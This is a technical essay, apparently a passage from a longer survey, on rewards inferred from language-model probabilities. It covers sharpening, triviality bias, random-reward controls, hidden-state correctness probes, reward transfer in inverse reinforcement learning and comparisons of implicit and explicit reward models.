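| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At full entropy weight, training returns the policy that supplied the reward. A different model trained on this reward would also move towards that policy, because maximizing $\log \hat\pi$ plus entropy is the same as minimizing the student's KL divergence from the teacher. This is the objective of on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own outputs, scored token by token with a teacher's probabilities. Li and colleagues suggest training students on a teacher's endogenous reward as an improvement on imitation, but they did not test this, and at full entropy weight it is a form of imitation. At lower weights, the policy moves further towards the response that was initially most probable, which in this example is the worst one.

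Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this *sharpening*. They analyze it using a KL penalty with coefficient β, which makes the best policy proportional to $\hat\pi^{\,1+1/\beta}$. With β = 1, the bread probabilities are again 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Li and colleagues trained with β = 0.01, which gives an exponent of 101. The best policy then puts nearly all its probability on "No", although a real training run may not reach that policy.

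Li and colleagues explain that a second round adds nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward read out of it. This is strictly true only of a policy trained without a bonus or penalty. After a first round at half weight, a second round at half weight would sharpen the bread probabilities further, to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02, but it would add no new evidence about which answer is right.

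Sharpening can still be useful. Finding a model's most probable response is computationally hard in the worst case, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy. Picking the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable response. If the bread answers had probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, this method would start with "Yes", at 0.6, and end with "Yes, briefly", although "No" is the most probable complete answer. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This was often more accurate than choosing token by token. For one small model on the MATH benchmark, correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Sharpening makes existing knowledge easier to use in that case, but it makes an existing error more frequent on the bread prompt.

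### Collapse towards trivial text

In open-ended writing, the most probable text is rarely the best. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models to write, using the models' own log-probabilities as the reward. The policy drifted towards predictable, formulaic text with less variety, which they call *triviality bias*. They also prove that, without a penalty or bonus, the policy maximizes this reward in any given context by putting all probability on the most likely token.

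Their correction uses two versions of the same model, a generalist $\pi_b$ and a specialist $\pi_s$ fine-tuned on high-quality writing. The reward for a token is

$$\log \pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b},$$

where $k$ and λ are positive numbers that set the strength and shape of the correction. Suppose both are 1. A token with a probability of 0.9 under both models gets −0.11, and the correction is zero. A more distinctive token might have a probability of 0.10 under the specialist and 0.02 under the generalist. Its log-probability is −2.30, but the correction adds 1.45 and raises the reward to −0.85. The distinctive token still scores lower, though by much less.

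Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of a collection of 20,000 writing samples and used the prompts from the other half for reinforcement learning. Language models judged the results. On LongBench-Write, a test of long texts, the model scored 83.1 after fine-tuning, 84.5 after training on the plain endogenous reward and 86.3 with the correction. On literature and arts, one of the domains of WritingBench, the scores were 63.1, 64.6 and 67.8 respectively. Training on the plain reward improved on fine-tuning alone in eight of nine measures, so the collapse, a loss of variety, limited the gains but did not prevent them.

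Three language models marked the outstanding sentences in 10,000 texts. On average, the endogenous reward was slightly lower for these sentences (−1.11) than for ordinary ones (−1.08), while the corrected reward was higher for them (−0.80 versus −0.93). When the two rewards were used to pick out the marked sentences, the endogenous reward found 20.7% of them and the corrected reward found 35.8%.

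The correction contains information that the specialist's probabilities lack, because it also draws on the model from before fine-tuning. But when the researchers removed the log-probability and trained on the weighted log-ratio alone, the LongBench-Write score fell to 76.2, below the 83.1 of the specialist they had started from. One likely reason is that a log-ratio measures how much fine-tuning raised a token's probability, and a token can have a high ratio but still be a poor choice. Wang and colleagues also warn that the ratio becomes unstable where the generalist's probability is tiny.

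### Gains in mathematics and the random-reward control

To test the second theorem, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the reward, so the reward passed the independence test. The trained model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Its score rose from 63.0 to 67.4 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 12.1 to 22.8 on Minerva, another problem set. They compared the trained model only with the original model.

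That comparison is not enough for this model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with rewards that had little or nothing to do with right answers. Correct rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, from 49.4%. Rewarding responses by coin toss raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label by 24.1. The same rewards almost always failed to help Llama and OLMo, two other model families.

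Much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did this in 65% of them, although it could not run the code, and these solutions were right far more often than the others. Training on spurious rewards raised the share above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" improved accuracy by 15 points without any training.

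Researchers disagree about how random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a feature of their training algorithm that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, which favors whatever the model already does. With a 20% limit, a token at 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal by itself. In their experiments, clipping lowered entropy, but lower entropy alone did not improve performance. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models.

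Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account by tracing how training with spurious rewards activates memorized answers inside the network.

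The starting scores are also a problem. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, which Li and colleagues used, considerably lowers the scores of untrained Qwen models, so part of an apparent gain from training is only the model adapting to the format. The untrained model's MATH-500 score was 63.0 in one of these studies and 49.4 in the other, a difference three times as large as the gain from the endogenous reward. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, three of them about rewards based on a model's confidence. Most of the seven reported starting scores that were too low, and in quite a few the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one.

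The improvement from 33.0 to 38.8 is therefore weak evidence about the content of the endogenous reward. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a standard control, along with tests on several model families. Wang and colleagues did test a second family. Training on the endogenous reward raised the math average of a fine-tuned Qwen model from 44.1 to 48.9, but that of a fine-tuned Llama model only from 30.9 to 31.9. This pattern looks like the one for random rewards. Their training also included a reference solution for every problem, which is outside information.

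### Correctness in the hidden states

One can also read a model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The model computes its output probabilities from these states, which may contain information that never reaches the output. The formula for the endogenous reward suggests an example, since a token's log-probability depends on $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ and so shows which token is better but not how good the situation is. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this relation as motivation, not proof, in its search for neurons that predict $V$, the prospects of a partial solution.

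Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, looked for correctness directly in a model's hidden states. They took the difference between these states at the beginning and end of its written reasoning, then averaged the differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions. They count a new solution as correct if its difference is closer to the average for correct solutions. The work appeared at the ACL conference in 2026 as *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

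This simple rule was right 80.9% of the time on AIME 2024 solutions written by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o as a judge. On solutions by a stronger model, Polaris-4B, it was right 81.1% of the time. That is only slightly more often than calling every solution correct, which would have been right 79.2% of the time.

Liang and colleagues compared hidden states with output probabilities as ways to rank a model's solutions, sampling 64 solutions per problem. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a majority vote got 56.7% of the AIME 2024 problems right, and so did DeepConf, which ranks solutions by the model's confidence in its tokens. A vote among the 16 solutions ranked highest using the hidden states got 70.0%. On AIME 2025, the majority vote got 36.7%, DeepConf 30.0% and the hidden-state vote 43.3%. With a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, DeepConf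 and the hidden-state vote tied at 93.3% on AIME 2024 and 86.7% on AIME 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the largest advantage was four problems. Still, the results suggest that hidden states can reveal errors that a poorly calibrated model's probabilities don't.

Unlike the endogenous reward, this reward requires someone to check 20,000 solutions first, and those labels are information from outside the policy. Next-token training also does not seem to be enough to produce a clear signal. In a comparison of four models, the two trained only by imitation separated right from wrong so weakly that ranking their solutions barely improved on a majority vote, if at all. The two trained by reinforcement learning did much better and could also rank the solutions of the imitation-trained models. When Polaris-4B ranked the solutions of Qwen3-4B, one of the imitation-trained models, accuracy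 was 83.3%, compared with 80.0% when Qwen3-4B ranked its own. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback on wrong answers, which imitation never provides.

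## What theory says about reusing an inferred reward when the environment changes

The DPO reward and the endogenous reward are both calculated from a policy's probabilities. Research on inverse reinforcement learning has examined how well inferred rewards can be reused when the environment's dynamics change, and the results are mostly discouraging for rewards of this kind. Plain text is an exception, unless it operates tools.

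### Many rewards for one policy

A reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behavior. An entropy bonus rules out this trivial case, because each reward then has exactly one best policy. But each policy still has many rewards. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a result by Cao and colleagues that lists them all. Take a policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any number $v(s)$ for each situation $s$. Then π is the best policy for the reward

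$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here λ is the weight of the entropy bonus, γ is the discount on later rewards, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to $s'$. In a problem with 100 situations, 100 numbers remain free however long we watch the expert. If we set them all to zero, the reward is λ times the policy's log-probability. This reward explains the behavior as well as any other, but it has no term for where the actions lead.

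The terms in $v$ are a form of *potential-based shaping*. Designers often add bonuses to a reward to guide a learner, which can go wrong. A courier who gains a point for each street closer to the café, but loses none for riding away, can earn points forever by circling. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form assigns a potential Φ to every situation and adds

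$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. With no discount, the bonuses on any route from the bakery to the café add up to Φ(café) − Φ(bakery). Every route gets the same total, so the best one stays the best. Without knowledge of the dynamics, this is the only kind of bonus that is sure to leave the best policy unchanged.

The cancellation works on any map if the bonus depends on the place the courier actually reaches. It can fail if the bonus for each turn was calculated from where that turn led before the streets changed. To preserve the best policy, the bonus for each action has to be recomputed for the new dynamics.

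### A lift with crossed wires

Suppose the café is upstairs and the courier takes a lift with two buttons. Button *a* takes her to the café, which is worth 1, and button *b* takes her to the cellar, which is worth 0. Standing in the lift is worth 1, because she can press *a*. The advantages are therefore 0 for *a* and −1 for *b*.

An electrician now crosses the wires. Under the reward for floors, the best action is now *b*, which leads to the café. The old advantages are still highest for *a*, which now leads to the cellar.

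Shaping produces the same two numbers but assigns them to floors. If the lift has a potential of 1 and both floors have a potential of 0, arriving at the café earns 1 − 1 = 0 and arriving in the cellar earns 0 − 1 = −1. After the rewiring, this shaped reward correctly gives 0 to *b* and −1 to *a*.

A policy assigns probabilities to the buttons. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy for the original lift presses *a* with probability 0.73 and *b* with probability 0.27. The log-probabilities are −0.31 and −1.31, again one point apart. Rewiring the lift doesn't change these values, so *a* still has the higher one.

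Crossed wires are a drastic change, but smaller changes can also cause trouble. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward gives 3 points for moving straight right, −3 for straight left and 0 for other moves. A second gives −3 for straight right, 3 for straight left, 3 for either diagonal to the right and −3 for either diagonal to the left. On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so no amount of behavior there could distinguish them. On a dry grid, where the agent moves in the direction it chooses, it would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

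The paper proves that whenever the old and new dynamics differ, even in a single state, some reward fits the old behavior perfectly but is as wrong as possible under the new dynamics. This is a worst case over all conceivable rewards, many of them contrived. A learner that prefers simple rewards may do better if the true reward is simple.

### Optimizing an advantage again

When researchers try to learn a reward from people's preferences, they may learn an advantage function instead. They usually assume that people choose between two short stretches of behavior by comparing the reward collected in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that people instead compare *regret*, meaning how far each stretch falls short of the best possible decisions. In one of their examples, each step has a reward of −1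 and both stretches last two steps, so their total rewards are equal. But one stretch is optimal and the other has a regret of 4, and most people would presumably prefer the optimal one. If preferences work this way, the function fitted to them is the optimal advantage, although its users call it a reward.

Treating the advantage as a reward does little harm in a fixed environment. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage, so the highest total a policy can collect is zero, which it gets by always taking a best action. Optimizing the advantage therefore gives a policy that is optimal for the original reward. It can also speed up learning, because each action's advantage already accounts for its later consequences.

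This argument does not depend on where the actions lead, so it also holds in the rewired lift and in any other environment with the same states and actions. Optimizing the old advantages returns the old policy, even in environments where that policy has become bad.

The same is true of a log-ratio. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that supplied the reward. If we train a new policy π with the same reference model and the same β, its average reward minus the KL penalty in any situation is

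$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}).$$

The right-hand side is never positive, and it is zero only when π copies $\pi_{\text{old}}$. So copying is optimal under any dynamics, and the log-ratio fails the reuse test under these conditions. A smaller penalty can lead to a different policy, but not a reliably better one, because it makes the agent seek out situations where training moved the old policy far from the reference model, whether or not those situations are now good.

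Another problem is that learned advantages are only approximate. Adding the same amount to every step doesn't change how well the function fits preferences between stretches of equal length, so the best action in a state may score above or below zero. If a loop back to the same state has a positive total, an agent that maximizes the sum will repeat it forever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared maximizing the sum with picking the highest-scoring action at each step. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better.

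Knox and colleagues apply the same interpretation to reward models for chatbots, including explicit ones. Someone may prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question because the conversation will probably go better afterwards. That preference depends on a forecast of how the user will respond. An explicit reward model trained on it will learn the forecast too, so a reward model can learn an advantage even when it has its own weights.

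### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to prevent the reward from referring to actions at all. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method known as AIRL. A classifier learns to tell the expert's actions from those of a policy, and the policy learns to fool the classifier. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

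$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a learned function. Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than 1/2. This requires $e^f = \pi$, so $f$ is the expert's log-probability. The unrestricted method therefore arrives at the same kind of reward as reading one out of a language model, and Fu and colleagues warn that it is tied to the original dynamics.

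They replace $f$ with $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ scores states and $h$ captures the shaping. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the dynamics are deterministic and connect the states well enough for $g$ and $h$ to be separated, then $g$ recovers the true reward and $h$ recovers the value function, each up to a constant. In the lift, $g$ would score the café one point higher than the cellar.

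Fu and colleagues first tested this in random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. When the dynamics changed, the state-only reward led to the best possible policy, while the reward that could depend on actions led to one only slightly better than acting at random. In a maze whose walls moved after training, only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal. The other methods favored the old path, which was now blocked.

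In the hardest test, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Optimizing the state-only reward taught it to turn and crawl on its hind legs, with a score of 130.3. A policy copied from the intact robot with GAIL, an imitation method that recovers no reward, scored −58.8, while optimizing the true reward scored 315.5. GAN-GCL, another method for learning rewards, scored −43.4 with a state-only reward and −44.8 without that restriction, so restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself, though GAN-GCL had already done poorly on the original task.

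Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 when the reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not. A state-only reward cannot directly penalize actions, for example for the energy a movement uses.

### Watching experts in several environments

If the reward must depend on actions, observing experts perform the same task in two environments with different dynamics can narrow it down. Each environment leaves one free number per state, but both sets of numbers must produce the same reward. Rolland and colleagues write this condition as a system of linear equations, one for each state-action pair, with $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns for $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank $2|\mathcal{S}|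 - 1$. In all 100 random problems they tried, with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35.

Some rewards cannot be fully identified, however many experts are observed. For example, if the wind on a grid changes independently of what the agent does, adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the wind doesn't affect the agent's choices. Such a reward can still transfer to new environments. On a windy grid with 400 states, observing experts under four wind distributions was enough to find the best policy for any other distribution, although the reward was never fully identified.

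These conditions assume that we know the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows what can go wrong with a finite number of demonstrations. In its example, the true reward favors one of two states. Actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The rank condition holds, but the opposite of the true reward fits both experts almost perfectly, because the experts can do almost nothing to reveal their preference. In a third environment, where actions do matter, the reversed reward makes the agent leave the good state whenever it can.

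Instead of asking only whether two environments differ, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much they differ. Each environment has a set of changes to the reward that leave its best policy unaffected, and they calculate the angle θ between these sets. (It is the second of several angles, because the first is always zero.) If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

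$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. The guarantee at 10 degrees is about 66 times weaker than at 90 degrees. The other constants can also make the bound very loose, so it is better at showing which environments to choose than at predicting a loss.

They tested this on a grid with one expert facing a north wind and another facing an east wind. One of the new environments had no wind but shifted the actions, so that each did what another had done before. The learned reward transferred better when the experts' winds had been stronger, because stronger winds made the experts' two environments differ more.

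A reward learned from one expert can still transfer to an environment with similar dynamics, with an error that grows with the difference between the environments. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards. If two environments are nearly the same, a fault in the reward that cancels out in one can do serious damage in the other only if the rewards are very large.

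Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. Villin and colleagues estimate which parts of the reward are still uncertain and ask the expert for demonstrations where those parts would affect behavior most. In a set of 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations in actively chosen mazes worked as well as 100 collected by cycling through the mazes. The method often chose mazes whose goals were unreachable. If the expert wanders evenly through such a maze, the learner can infer that no reachable square is worth more than another. Their bound for new environments still includes an error that more demonstrations cannot reduce, which comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

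### Plain text and tool use

In a single plain-text response, choosing "Yes" always adds "Yes" to the end of the text, so nothing corresponds to the crossed wires. The forecasts in the token scores also cancel when the scores are added up over a complete response, as they did for DPO. Transferring the reward then means using it with new prompts, new kinds of response and new starting models.

With a new starting model, reusing the inferred reward can in principle work better than copying the old policy. Suppose the new model gives "No", "Yes, briefly" and "Yes, sliced" probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The log-ratios from the earlier bread example were −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Optimizing them from this model with β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.17 and 0.78, for an average true reward of 1.74, compared with 1.35 from copying the old policy. Reuse does better here because the new model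 already gave the best answer the highest probability, and the log-ratios add the human preferences to that. Copying discards the new model's probabilities. The calculation assumes that the log-ratios are accurate for whatever the new model writes, which only experiments with real models can establish.

Restricting the reward to states, as AIRL does, would not help with plain text. A text contains every token that produced it, so a reward for texts can still favor particular tokens, and the restriction rules out no reward functions. AIRL's guarantee also requires states that can be reached from several others, but a text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token.

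The swap problem returns when a model's tokens call tools. Suppose an agent that books train tickets has learned to call a search function with "sort=1", which lists the cheapest tickets first. An update then reverses the order. The old log-ratio still favors "sort=1", and by the argument above, optimizing it again with the same reference model and β only reproduces the old policy. A reward based on the ticket's price would favor the other setting. Restricting the reward to states is therefore useful again here, provided that "state" means the booking and not the transcript that led to it.

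When a tool's output is partly random, the sum of log-ratios no longer equals the total reward plus a constant, because it measures the quality of the agent's decisions and leaves out luck. Suppose a web search finds a useful page half the time, and the agent needs that page to complete its task. Searching is the best action, so its advantage is zero. If every other step is also the best available, the advantages add up to zero whether the agent succeeds and gets a reward of 1 or fails and gets 0.

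Conversation has the same structure, because users' replies are part of the dynamics. Knox and colleagues point out that developers nevertheless trained chatbots as if each reply were an isolated choice. If the fitted function is an advantage function, this training works for a fixed population of users, because the score already includes later consequences. A reward that could be optimized again for different users would have to be separated from the forecast of those consequences. Knox and colleagues describe a regret-based method for doing this but consider it hard to apply to tasks as complex as those of language models.

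The transfer experiments by Fu, Rolland, Schlaginhaufen, Villin and their colleagues used grids, mazes, small random problems, a model of a firm's investments and simulated robots, but no language models. The prediction for tool-using agents follows from the algebra, in which each situation is either the same as before or new. But a language model's input may describe the change. If the updated search function comes with a description of its new sorting order, the text before the call is different, and a policy that has learned to follow such descriptions may already give the new setting a higher probability. Its log-ratio could then favor the right call. The danger is greatest when a tool changes and nothing in the text indicates it.

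## Controlled comparisons of implicit and explicit reward models

For plain text, an inferred reward can in principle be reused if its scores stay accurate on prompts and responses outside its training data. Researchers have tested this accuracy by training implicit and explicit reward models side by side and comparing how well they rank new responses.

Many published comparisons change several things at once. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, an implicit reward model taken from the DPO-trained model Tulu 3 8B picked the better of two responses 55.4% of the time, compared with 70.0% for an explicit one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. But the two started from different language models and were trained on different data, so the gap may have little to do with how they compute the reward.

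### One model, two readouts

A controlled comparison trains two copies of the same language model on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Only the *readout* differs, meaning the step that turns the network's internal activity into a score. The explicit reward model takes the hidden state $h_{x,y}$ that the network reaches after reading the prompt $x$ and the whole response $y$, and multiplies it by a list of learned weights $u$, so that

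$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}.$$

The implicit reward model keeps the original output layer and uses β times the log-ratio as its reward. The usual measure is *ranking accuracy*, the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. A tie counts as half, and random guessing gives 50%.

The identity behind DPO gives little reason to expect implicit and explicit reward models to differ. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that DPO and the standard pipeline lead to the same policy if both kinds of reward model can express the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. They also note that a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from.

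According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, DPO can reverse the order of preferences if none of the policies it can choose from corresponds to the true reward. Even when the implicit and explicit reward models can both represent the true reward, many other rewards will fit a limited set of comparisons equally well.

### Near parity until the data change

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran the first systematic comparison. They used three training sets and three language models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The training sets were HH-RLHF, which contains human choices between chatbot answers; Arena, which contains votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena; and UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4. Each reward model ranked held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained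 on and pairs from five other datasets.

On held-out pairs from the training set, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the runs. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of the runs, and the implicit models' accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

Testing on a different dataset changed accuracy much more than the choice of readout did. Averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training set, the explicit models' accuracy fell from 76.6% on held-out pairs from the training dataset to 66.3% on other datasets, and the implicit models' fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. Accuracy on held-out pairs also did not reliably predict which kind of model would do better on other datasets. When Gemma-7B was trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit model was more accurate than the explicit one on held-out pairs (75.3% versus 71.7%) but less accurate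 on the other datasets (66.3% versus 68.3%).

These datasets differ in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately, using the smallest model, Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, had Llama 3 8B generate new responses and used GPT-4 to choose between them. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

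After training on Arena, however, the implicit version of Gemma-2B scored about one point higher than the explicit version on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. It also scored higher on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, with 60.1% against 56.3%. After training on either of the other two datasets, the explicit version scored 6 to 7 points higher on RewardBench.

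The comparison was not perfectly controlled either. The researchers tuned each readout separately, and the best settings were one pass through the data for the explicit models and two passes at a lower learning rate for the implicit ones. Tuning them separately gives both a fair chance, but part of the difference between them could come from these different training schedules.

To test whether a few points of accuracy matter in training, Lin and colleagues used each reward for *iterative DPO*. In each round, the policy writes eight responses per prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. They started from Gemma-2B and measured the policy's win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval, corrected for length. Ordinary DPO raised the win rate from 5.88% to 10.09%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.86% with the explicit reward but only to 11.13%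 with the implicit one.

### Why an implicit reward follows tokens

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by calculating how one training step changes the score of a response outside the training data. To make the calculation tractable, they assumed that training changes only the readout, not the hidden states.

Suppose the step uses a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The explicit score of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ then changes by

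$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}} = \eta\, g \; h_{\bar x,\bar y} \cdot \big(h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big),$$

where η is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight that is larger when the model ranks the training pair badly. The score rises if the new response's hidden state is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Hidden states largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer should benefit even if it shares no words with the original.

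For the implicit score, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the hidden states just before the two tokens by a coefficient. If $a$ is the token in the new response, $b$ the token in the training response, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ the texts before them, this coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a \mid s_b) - \pi(b \mid s_a) + \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s_a)\,\pi(v \mid s_b),$$

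where $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The sum adds the terms for the chosen response and subtracts those for the rejected one. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens. For different tokens it can be negative, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Learning that an answer is good can therefore lower the score of its paraphrase.

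Suppose the model answers the earlier question "Can I freeze bread?" with one word, and gives "Yes", "No", "Sure" and "Nope" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A training step that prefers "Yes" to "No" changes their implicit scores in the proportions +0.9, −1.1, −0.1 and −0.1. "Sure" and "Nope" remain tied because the step adjusted the output weights for "Yes" and "No" only. Both lost a little because probabilities must add up to one. An explicit model would favor "Sure" over "Nope" after the same step if its hidden states group expressions of agreement together.

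Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for one-token responses, assuming that both readouts can fit the training data perfectly. The implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, no matter how long it trains. The explicit model can do better, depending on how well the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones. In real training the hidden states also change, so the theorem suggests a mechanism but doesn't establish its strength.

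### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

To test the mechanism when all weights can change, Razin and colleagues trained four small language models on prompts asking whether they agree with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: never". After training, both the explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit models had an accuracy of about 0.02, meaning they almost always preferred the wrong answer.

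The particular wording may partly explain why accuracy fell so far below chance. Two of the four rejected responses in training began with "My", as did both paraphrases of the chosen responses, such as "My response would be absolutely". A model that had learned to give lower scores to responses beginning with "My" would get these pairs wrong. The theory predicts this kind of reliance on tokens, but other paraphrases might have produced less extreme results.

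The main experiment used more natural data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. One set of reward models was trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of math solutions. Both readouts used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data, and both ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, so any difference on the tests comes from how they generalize. The table gives average accuracies in percent. GPT-4.1 produced the paraphrases and translations.

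| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench math | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
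| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench math | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The explicit models did better when the wording or language changed but the subject stayed the same. They also did much better on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Razin and colleagues explain this by saying that new chat responses resemble old ones more in meaning than in wording. When the subject changed from chat to math or code, the implicit models did as well or better. Models trained on math scored close to chance on all versions of UltraFeedback, whichever readout they used. Generative reward models that answer "Yes" or "No" showed much the same pattern as the explicit ones.

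The math results are hard to interpret as evidence that the models know math. The implicit models did far better on RewardBench math after training on chat (73.7%) than after training on math (51.5%). The explicit models reached 98.8% after training on only 1,000 math pairs, higher than their accuracy on held-out pairs from their own training set. Good and bad solutions in these datasets may differ in style or format, and the two readouts may pick up different features of this kind.

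The results also agree only partly with the earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which found near parity on held-out pairs. In the new results, the implicit models trailed by 10.6 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. One possible reason is that the earlier study trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tuned each readout separately. The explicit models' advantage on other datasets is easier to reconcile with the new results, because those datasets mostly contained chat, summaries and answers to everyday questions, which differ less from the training data than math or code does.

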